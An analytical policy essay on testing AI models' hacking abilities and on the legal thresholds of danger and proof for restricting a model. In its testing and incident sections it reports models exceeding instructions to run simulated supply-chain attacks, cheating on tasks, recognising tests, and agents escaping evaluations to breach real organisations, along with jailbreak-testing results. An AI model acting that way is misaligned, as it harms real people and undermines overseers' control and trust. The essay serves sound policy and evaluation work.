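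The agencies also gave Kimi K3 a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. This gap is large even allowing for chance. But the tasks measure only one kind of skill, and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it was based on this set alone.

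CAISI puts models on a common scale by using the record of which models solve which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 91% of the time. In an earlier assessment, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and still behind the leading American models. Such comparisons help track who is ahead, but the scale doesn't show how able a model must be to become dangerous.

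Comparing test results across models can also remove the case for singling one out, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly available closed models had already finished The Last Ones. In a separate study, AISI estimated that the best open model trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics made a similar argument about Mythos Preview, saying that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

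The lack of a catastrophe in the weeks after a launch is weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly when the public version has safeguards. Testers who compare each model only with the previous one can also miss a large change that happens gradually. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chances of success by 10% relative to the one before, they together multiply those chances by about 2.6, though no single increase would look alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do without AI, would reveal the total increase.

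### Testing the safeguards

Both agencies usually switch off a model's safeguards when they measure its capabilities, because refusals would hide what it can do. A developer can then object that the agencies tested a version the public cannot use. OpenAI made a similar objection about tests in December, saying that UK AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber.

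This objection is fair if an official uses the results to describe what an ordinary customer could do. But some tests still need to be run with the safeguards off, because someone might get round them or steal the model, and an official needs to know what would then be possible. Testers should test the safeguards separately and report both sets of results.

For that test, skilled people try to get the model to do what its safeguards forbid, and record how long it takes. DSIT reported that UK AISI had found some kind of bypass for every system it tried, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Needing several hours of expert work would probably stop a casual troublemaker but wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service. The time needed can also fall suddenly. In February 2026,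 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Testing safeguards can change how models rank by risk. In the joint assessment, the American models were better at hacking, but CAISI had disabled their safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were in place and did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Someone unskilled at jailbreaking might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3, even though it was less capable.

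### Models that notice the test

Testers can struggle to hide a test from the model being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source AI agent inside a sealed test environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, according to AISI.

This matters most for tests of *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In September UK AISI reported on a simulated security test of GPT-6 Astra, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond its instructions and completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

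Unclear instructions could explain some of this. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

The institute named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these results. It could bias the measured rate in either direction. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, which would make the true rate higher than 29.2%, or it might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, which would make the true rate lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning that a lack of observed failures in the developer's own tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

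Models also cheat, which UK AISI defines as doing something prohibited or out of scope to reach the goal of a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried this at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 12.6% of the time. A model that finds the answer through a mistake in the test passes without showing the skill being tested, so a pass can overstate its ability. To catch this, testers have to read the records of what the model did instead of relying on the score, which is laborious but straightforward.

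### From a simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones has no defenders to watch for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network imitates that of a company doing confidential research. Experts had reviewed its security, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberate way in.

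Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 74% to 100%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Its typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

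The institute's caveats, set out in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), matter more than the statistics. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. The testers had turned off some Windows security features that didn't work properly in the simulation. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the results apply to an intruder who already has a foothold. Every attempt shared that mistake, so repeating the test could not correct for it.

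In some ways the simulation is harder to attack than a real target, because Zero Energy was small and tidy, while real companies have forgotten old machines and careless employees. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. That seems right, since the tests provide strong evidence of danger to organisations with no one watching the network, but little evidence about those with a good team on duty all night.

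Testers can close part of the gap by using real products. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither solved any at the top "elite" level. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that Astra could combine several flaws to take control of a computer through its web browser. This finding contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its safety framework. One confirmed success like that shows that the capability exists, even if nobody knows how often the model would repeat it.

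### Incidents as evidence

Real incidents are a second kind of evidence. In July 2026, autonomous agents broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

In late July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a routine test. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that only two of the 19 unauthorised actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the instructions had identified which networks were in scope.

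The objection that the target was only a simulation doesn't apply to real incidents. The September results are also more credible because models had already done similar things outside a simulation. UK AISI now uses information from past incidents to design its tests, though it warns that this won't reveal kinds of failure nobody has seen before.

These incidents show that a model can cause harm outside a laboratory and that the people running it may fail to contain it. But officials can't use them to estimate how often a publicly released model would cause harm. UK AISI could count its runs, but for most incidents nobody knows how many similar uses passed without trouble or how many breaches went unnoticed. These incidents also happened while testers were asking models to hack, which most customers don't do.

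### What a test report should state

An official deciding whether to hold back a model will usually see a summary, and a bare score or a label such as "high risk" would hide most of the problems above. A usable report should state:

- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were on;
- what threat the task represents, and which parts of a real attack it leaves out;
- how much time, money and expertise went into getting the best performance, and whether the model was still improving at the end;
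- the number of attempts and successes, with an interval, and the reason for leaving out any attempt;
- how people without the model did on the same task, and how models already available did;
- how long it took skilled testers to get past the safeguards;
- how the test differed from real conditions, and whether each difference made the task easier or harder;
- anything that went wrong, including cheating and signs that the model had noticed the test;
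- what the testers conclude, and what evidence would change their minds.

The CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 already covers much of this in a few pages. It gives the number of attempts and the token limit, explains that the American models ran without safeguards, and lists the ways in which The Last Ones is easier than a real network. But its main findings compare Kimi K3 with other models, so an official would still have to ask how much Kimi K3 helps a human attacker.

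The conclusion also needs to include the conditions of the test. For Zero Energy, a report could state that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some internal systems already within reach, took over a small simulated company that had no human defenders in 12 of 12 attempts. "AI can now hack a hardened company" leaves out those conditions, which an official would need to know.

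## How grave and how near must the danger be?

A test report describes what a model did under certain conditions. An official must still decide whether the danger outside the laboratory is grave and near enough to justify holding the model back. American judges have faced a similar problem for more than a century, because governments have often wanted to silence people whose words might cause violence or help an enemy. The judges' best-known answer is *clear and present danger*, a constitutional test for whether speech poses a danger grave and near enough to justify restricting it.

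The test is about how much danger should trigger action, and it doesn't settle how sure officials must be of their estimate. Two officials could agree that a one-in-ten chance of a blackout is enough to act on, even if one calculated that figure from years of data on attacks and the other guessed it.

### From antiwar leaflets to imminent lawless action

The test was first used to uphold prison sentences. During the First World War, the Socialist leaders Charles Schenck and Elizabeth Baer circulated leaflets suggesting that the draft was a form of involuntary servitude, according to Truett in *Schenck v. United States (1919)*. A jury convicted them under the Espionage Act of 1917. Justice Holmes, who had defended vague laws in *Nash* six years earlier, upheld the convictions in *Schenck v. United States*. He wrote that free speech would not protect a man who falsely shouted fire in a theatre,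 and that the government could likewise punish words that created "a clear and present danger" of an evil Congress had a right to prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree".

Holmes didn't require the danger to be very near. He upheld the convictions without proof that anyone had avoided the draft because of the leaflets. A week later he upheld two more, both of which Justice William Douglas described in his separate opinion in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). One defendant had published articles criticising the war, and Holmes thought it enough that the newspaper circulated where "a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame". The other, Eugene Debs, a former Socialist candidate for president, received a ten-year sentence for denouncing the war as a pursuit of profits, according to Teaching American History's *Schenck v. United States*.

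Later in 1919, in *Abrams v. United States*, the Court upheld the convictions of more opponents of the war. Holmes dissented because he saw no "present danger of immediate evil", though he still stood by *Schenck*. Within a year, the judge who invented the test had used it both to uphold Schenck's conviction and to argue that Abrams should go free.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders who had agreed to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. It borrowed a formula from Judge Learned Hand of the appeals court, who had asked whether the "gravity of the 'evil', discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction needed to avoid the danger. In modern notation, the government may act if

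*G* × *p* > *C*,

where *G* is how bad the harm would be, *p* is its probability and *C* is the cost of the restriction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths would count the same as the certain loss of ten lives.

The formula suits AI in that it gives weight to rare disasters. But if *G* is large enough, almost any *p* is enough to justify action. If an official fears that a model could kill all eight billion or so people alive, even a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion. The formula also has no term for time. The jury in *Dennis* had to find that the defendants meant to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit", which might have meant decades later or never.

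The Court tightened the test in *Brandenburg*. A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television crew to film a gathering on an Ohio farm, where hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if he aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

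Douglas agreed with the result but wanted to abandon "clear and present danger". He wrote that the threats in the cases he had read were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. He thought *Dennis* had turned the trial of some teachers of Marxism into a political trial. The history he recounts is a good reason to distrust any official who justifies action by the gravity of a danger alone.

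*Brandenburg* is about persuasion, though, whereas a dangerous AI model mostly provides practical help. A criminal who asks a model to write an attack on a hospital's network has already decided to commit the crime. The closer precedents are cases where the government tried to stop someone from publishing dangerous information.

### Stopping a publication in advance

A *prior restraint* is a government order that forbids a publication before it appears, instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) explain that courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional, and that merely citing national security doesn't overcome this presumption. Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models, so their warnings about the legal obstacles deserve some weight.

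In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. According to Mark and Scher, the test from this case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined, so they are an influential account of the burden but not the Court's official one.

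Eight years later, the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that the right to free speech was not absolute enough to protect information that could lead to everyone's death, and so to the end of all speech. While the case continued, a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

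Supporters of AI restrictions can point out that a judge was willing to act before anyone had built a bomb, because nobody could take back the design once it was published. Opponents can point out that the order failed. The article's author had pieced it together without access to classified documents, and other people could do the same. Anthropic made a similar argument when it said that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

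No terrorist group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb in the decades since. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped to prevent this, but for the years after 1979 a better explanation is that terrorists couldn't get plutonium or enriched uranium. The comparison with AI therefore depends on what an attacker lacks. An attacker with instructions for making a pathogen still needs equipment and skill, much as a bomb-maker needs plutonium, but one with a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack may need only a computer.

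The government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining a publication over a speculative risk, however terrible. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 make the risk of hacking much less speculative, but they caused nowhere near the damage Stewart had in mind.

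American courts allow licensing, a milder kind of restraint, if it comes with safeguards. The authorities must have clear standards and decide promptly, and if they refuse a licence, the government must justify the refusal and the courts must be able to review it. If a court treated Fable 5 as speech, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June directive would look weak by these measures, because he required licences without publishing any standard for granting them.

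American law doesn't always require an imminent danger before the government restricts speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such training without asking whether either organisation was about to attack the United States. It reasoned that even harmless help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence.

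Mark and Scher compare this to the release of an open-weight model, which would also save dangerous people money and effort. But the ban in *Holder* covered help to organisations the government had already named. Most people who download an open model have nothing to do with terrorism, so a ban on its release would restrict far more harmless activity.

### Is an AI model speech?

These protections matter less if an AI model isn't speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, or whether a language model's answers are.

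The leading case on software concerned Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export law required him to get a licence first. He argued that programmers use *source code*, the human-readable form of a program, to exchange ideas, and the lower federal courts agreed. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's ruling as not extending the same protection to *object code*, the machine-readable form. The ruling doesn't bind courts today. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

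Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the model's weights. People don't read trillions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and the numbers are closer to instructions for a machine. A critic could reply that this machine's function is to produce language, so its function is harder to separate from its expression than in a program that runs a lift. A developer might also publish weights so that other researchers can study them, which would make the publication more like Bernstein's, though still very different from a pamphlet.

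Legal scholars also disagree about whether a model's outputs are protected speech. Peter Salib argues that they are not. Eugene Volokh stresses the rights of listeners, noting that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access even to foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher take a middle position, arguing that a person who uses a model to write something keeps his own free-speech rights but the model has none.

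On that view, instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech. A law requiring a model to withhold them would restrict speech because of its content, so the government would have to show that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A narrow law could probably meet that test. American courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what software can be used for, including limits on files for making untraceable guns and on software that simulates nuclear reactions. Lawmakers would still be wise to follow Mark and Scher's advice and draft laws as if the courts will give models strong protection.

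### Four questions worth borrowing

A government can learn from these cases even where the First Amendment doesn't apply. British officials aren't bound by it at all, and an American court might decide that restricting a hosted model is ordinary regulation of a business. The strict threshold in *Brandenburg* reflects the special value of political argument, and a product launch may deserve less protection. But the judges had to work out what makes a danger serious enough to act on, and their work leaves an official with four useful questions:

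- How grave would the harm be?
- How likely is it, given what attackers can already do without the model?
- How soon could it happen?
- Would anything milder prevent it?

Hand's formula combines the gravity of a danger with its likelihood, and *Brandenburg* adds how soon the danger would arrive. The search for a milder measure comes partly from *Dennis*, where the Court allowed only as much restriction as was "necessary to avoid the danger", and partly from the later requirement that restrictions on speech be narrow.

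Suppose researchers find a jailbreak for a *hosted model*, one that runs only on its developer's computers, and can reliably get it to write working attacks on the software of small water utilities. The harm would be grave, since a town could lose its water supply, and it could happen as soon as tonight. It is fairly likely if criminals learn the technique and no other tool offers the same help. But the developer can block the technique, suspend suspicious accounts or switch off the model's programming functions for everyone until a repair is ready. An official should demand one of those steps before shutting down the whole model, because the utilities' own engineers may be using it to find the flaws before attackers do.

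Fable 5 was in roughly this position, except that Anthropic disputed how much help the jailbreak gave. Lutnick could have given the company a few days to block the technique and threatened a suspension if it didn't. Officials may have had a reason to think this would be too slow, but the public hasn't heard it.

Suppose another developer plans to publish the weights of an equally capable model in three weeks. The possible harm is the same, but it is more likely because users can remove the safeguards. It may also be further off, since nobody outside the company has the model yet. The milder options are available only before publication. The developer could offer a hosted version first, give the utilities early access, and publish the weights once the utilities have made repairs.

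The value of a delay depends on what other developers are doing. UK AISI has estimated that the best open model is four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. If a rival will publish a similar open model in five months, holding this one back gives the utilities at most five months. That may be long enough to repair a known flaw. If the danger were that the model could help someone make a pathogen, a five-month delay would help much less, because a software update can't protect people from a virus.

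When a developer uses a model only internally, officials will find it hard to judge how near the danger is, because there is no launch date and they may not know the model exists. Outsiders can't misuse the model unless they steal it or an employee helps them, but it may be the most capable one the company has. It can also do harm without being released, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation.

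Milder measures here include stronger protection for the weights, better-sealed test environments, and staff who watch the agents and can stop them. An order to stop using the model altogether would also stop the company from studying the model's faults. Such an order might still be right if the agents had repeatedly escaped and the company couldn't explain how. The free-speech objection to it would be weak because the company isn't trying to publish anything.

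### When an imminent danger is already too late

Requiring that the danger be imminent makes sense for a speech at a rally. If the Klan leader's audience had picked up their guns and set off for the nearest town, the police could have stopped them on the road. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that when there is time to answer a dangerous idea, the remedy is more speech rather than enforced silence.

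Officials can't recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied the file. If they wait until an attack is imminent, they may be able to catch the attacker, but they can't take the model away from everyone else who might try the same thing. On this view, a strict imminence requirement lets officials act against the model only when it is too late to contain it.

The reply is that requiring imminence protects people from officials who exaggerate. If an official predicts an attack this week and nothing happens, everyone will know by next week that the prediction was wrong, but nobody can ever disprove a prediction of catastrophe at some unspecified time. The government relied on such open-ended predictions against Debs and the Communists, whose revolution never came. It could do the same to an AI company that had annoyed the president, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with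 the administration when it received Lutnick's letter.

Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. Brandeis cared about timing because time allows for other remedies. The useful measure is therefore how close the government is to its last chance to prevent the harm, which may come long before the harm itself. With a hosted model, the developer can withdraw access at any time, so officials can usually wait until misuse looks close. With an open-weight model, their last chance comes just before publication, because the developer can't withdraw access afterward.

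Officials shouldn't be able to restrict a model only because its publication would be irreversible, since that is true of every open model, including harmless ones. They should also have to show that the harm is grave and reasonably likely, based on an ability that testers have demonstrated in this model rather than one they expect in its successor. And they should have to explain why repairs or other defences couldn't work after publication. Setting a fixed expiry date for the restriction would restore some of the discipline of requiring an imminent threat, because officials would have to present better evidence or allow publication.

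The idea works less well for a model that its developer keeps in-house. A thief could copy the weights at any time, so any moment could be the last chance to prevent the theft. An official could use that reasoning to justify permanent emergency control of every AI laboratory. Ordinary, standing security rules are a better answer to a danger that could arise at any time.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

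The American government acted on a similar idea when AI companies reported weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement of 2 December, published by the NSA, the agencies ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread". This left open a threat that was immediate for a few systems, or one that was widespread but ten years away. The agencies called this their "current assessment" and did not estimate how grave or how likely the harm was.

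They still called for upgrades "expeditiously", and the NSA's separate advisory, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, was more urgent. The NSA wanted operators to adopt *post-quantum cryptography*, stronger encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break many of today's codes.

Rushing to meet a distant threat makes sense because of a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The House Republican Policy Committee explains in *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) that an adversary copies encrypted messages it can't read and stores them until it can. Suppose an agency sends a message in 2026 naming an informant whose identity must stay secret until 2041. If an adversary copies the message and breaks the encryption in 2036, it will learn her name five years too soon. To prevent that harm, the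 agency would have to act before sending the message, ten years earlier.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the danger in much the same way. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He also said there was "no immediate threat" and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

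Britain kept its timetable, under which organisations should upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse insisted the deadlines "aren't optional". *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography* still recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The NSA's more urgent advice was mainly for people who run military and intelligence networks, whose secrets adversaries have the most reason to store.

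The agencies also had milder options than restricting the models, and a restriction would not have erased knowledge of the discoveries. The NSA asked operators to list where they use vulnerable encryption, require stronger encryption in new equipment and plan to replace hardware that can't be updated, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. CBS News reported that it also advised them to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't fix immediately. These steps cost money, but they protect against quantum computers as well as AI.

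Outsiders have little way to check the judgement that the threat isn't immediate. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but that he couldn't yet give all the details. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Their support is somewhat reassuring, but several of them made or learned of the discoveries in private, and some sell services that will benefit from the upgrade.

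The secrecy is reasonable because a full description might help an attacker before the repairs are finished. People can reasonably accept it when officials ask them to install better encryption. But if officials relied on the same undisclosed facts to take a model away from its users, those users couldn't tell whether the danger was near or officials had exaggerated it.

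## How much proof should be required?

People who can't see the evidence behind a restriction have to trust that it was strong enough. American law sets several levels of evidence that officials may need before they act against someone. For example, police need *probable cause* for an arrest or a search warrant. It means a fair probability, judged on all the circumstances.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error. Police would arrest many innocent people if they could act on a guess, and would leave many criminals at large if they first had to gather enough evidence for a conviction. No standard prevents both mistakes, so judges and lawmakers have to choose which to make more often.

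### The ladder of proof

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out the main levels of proof. Officials generally need less proof for actions that intrude less on someone. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), researchers asked 124 judges to express each level as a percentage. The last column gives their average answers.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use | Judges' average |
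|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that reasonably point to wrongdoing | A brief stop, or a pat-down for weapons | 42% |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Confining someone indefinitely in a mental hospital | 73% |
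| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The judge or jury is firmly convinced | A criminal conviction | 90% |

A hunch isn't enough for any of these. In one case, an airport officer stopped two travellers with similar bags because he thought they were trying to hide that they were together. He found cocaine, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had too little evidence beforehand to justify the stop. By the same reasoning, an official who withdraws an AI model on a hunch has acted badly even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

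The percentages are rough. Most of the judges sat in state trial courts and filled in the survey at training conferences between 2007 and 2012, so they may not be typical. They disagreed widely about the lower standards. The standard deviation for probable cause was almost 17 points, so if the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the judges put it below 33% or above 66%. Their average for reasonable suspicion is also hard to reconcile with a 1989 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that standard was "considerably less" than a preponderance. Federal judges' answers averaged lower, at 31% for reasonable suspicion and about 45% for probable cause, in a survey that the legal scholar McCauliff published in 1982. She concluded that the vague wording confused the people it was meant to guide and put constitutional rights at risk.

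Judges disagree much more about how much proof "probable cause" requires than about "beyond a reasonable doubt", which they have put at around 90% certainty on average in surveys going back to the 1960s. If Congress let officials hold back an AI model on "probable cause", different officials would probably apply very different thresholds.

### Probable cause without a percentage

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Susan Gates of selling drugs. According to the letter, she would drive their car to Florida, and he would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the boot. The police found that he had booked a flight. Federal agents watched him arrive, spend the night in a motel room registered in his wife's name, and head north by car with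 a woman the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found marijuana in the car and the house.

The Illinois courts threw out the evidence because the letter failed a two-part test. It didn't show how the writer knew about the drugs or why anyone should believe him. The Supreme Court abandoned that test and told judges to consider all the circumstances together. A tip that is weak in one respect can be strong enough in another to make up for it, and here the police had confirmed much of the story.

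In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer stopped a car and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the three men inside would say who owned the money or drugs, so the officer arrested them all. Joseph Pringle later confessed and said the others hadn't known about the drugs, and the police released them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Pringle's arrest, reasoning that any or all of the men might have known about the cocaine, since a dealer would be unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could testify against him.

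If only one of the men had owned the drugs and no evidence pointed to him in particular, each man would have had a one in three chance of being guilty. The Court did not calculate this probability, and said that probable cause was "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

But the justices still required evidence about the particular person. They contrasted Pringle's arrest with an earlier case in which police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers. They found heroin on one customer, but merely being in the tavern had not given them probable cause to search him. Likewise, an official should have evidence about a particular model, such as a test result, before holding it back, and not just evidence that its rivals have proved dangerous.

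Some lawyers would still like the standard of proof to be a number. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed a juvenile's robbery finding because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify proof "a search for fool's gold". *Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013) argues that a percentage would give complex cases a "false sense of precision", but that in some cases a vague standard has almost no advantages. AI testing may partly be one of those cases, because it already produces a number for how often a jailbreak succeeds, though not for the chance that a terrorist will use it.

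### Inspections without suspicion

For routine safety inspections, American officials need even less evidence against the particular person. San Francisco charged a tenant with a crime after he refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court agreed that he could insist on a warrant, but held that inspectors could get one without any reason to think that his particular home broke the rules. They only had to follow a reasonable policy for choosing buildings, based on factors such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

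The justices thought hardly any other method would work, because people can't see hazards such as faulty wiring from the street, and the occupant may not know about them. The search was also less intrusive than a criminal one because the inspector wasn't looking for evidence of a crime. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court required a warrant procedure for business premises too, and it later applied the *Camara* standard to workplace safety inspections.

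A dangerous ability in an AI model is like faulty wiring, in that outsiders can't see it and the developer may not have found it. On this reasoning, a government could test every model above a published compute threshold without evidence against any particular one. A developer could also check that the government had applied the threshold to everybody, which would be impossible if the threshold were classified. The justices wrote in *Camara* that without a warrant, an occupant had no way of knowing whether the inspection was necessary or how far the inspector's powers went. Developers have a similar complaint about the unpublished American framework.

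The Court allowed exceptions for emergencies. Officials had long been able to seize spoiled food or impose a quarantine without a warrant. A government that had just seen a jailbroken model used to shut down a power station could reasonably claim the same freedom for a few days.

### What makes a low standard tolerable

A good vague standard should become more predictable as decisions accumulate. Probable cause does badly on this measure. The justices admitted in *Gates* that one finding would seldom be a useful precedent for another. Probable cause is also a low standard, which is tolerable largely because of the checks around it.

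A neutral judge normally decides whether to issue a warrant, so that an officer keen to catch a criminal doesn't rule on his own evidence. Officers can sometimes make an arrest without a warrant, as in Pringle's case, but a judge can still review the arrest afterwards. Nobody neutral reviewed the evidence when Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June, though another official could have done so in a day or two.

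An officer who wants a warrant must also swear to specific facts. In *Gates* the justices recalled an old case in which an officer swore only that he "has cause to suspect and does believe" that there was illegal liquor on certain premises. That was not enough, because a judge would only have been approving the officer's own conclusion. Lutnick's letter came close to the same fault, because it gave no facts to support its warning. An official could easily do better with a two-page summary of a good test report.

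The size of the intrusion also matters. A search warrant covers a particular place, and police can't use it to search the whole street. Lutnick could have limited his open-ended directive to the models' programming functions, or to two weeks.

Finally, police can arrest a suspect on probable cause, but he goes free unless prosecutors later meet a higher standard at trial and prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Anthropic had no comparable hearing. The June directive therefore combined a low standard of proof with almost none of the protections that make one acceptable in policing, although the government could easily have provided most of them.

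### What the two mistakes cost

The right level of proof depends on how much society would lose from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. If officials hold back a safe model, society loses *D*, which includes lost sales and software that defenders couldn't repair in time. If officials release a dangerous model, society loses *H*, which is the harm the model does minus any good it does.

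The average cost of holding the model is (1 − *p*) × *D*, because holding is a mistake only if the model is safe. The average cost of releasing it is *p* × *H*. Holding is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. The formula is a version of the one from *Dennis*, solved for the probability.

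Suppose a month's delay would cost $0.5 billion and releasing a dangerous model would cost $20 billion. The break-even probability is then 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%, so officials should hold the model for a month even if there is only a 5% chance that it is dangerous. If a lasting ban would also cost $20 billion, the break-even probability is 20 / 40, or 50%, which is about 20 times as high. The same evidence about the same model could therefore justify a delay but not a ban.

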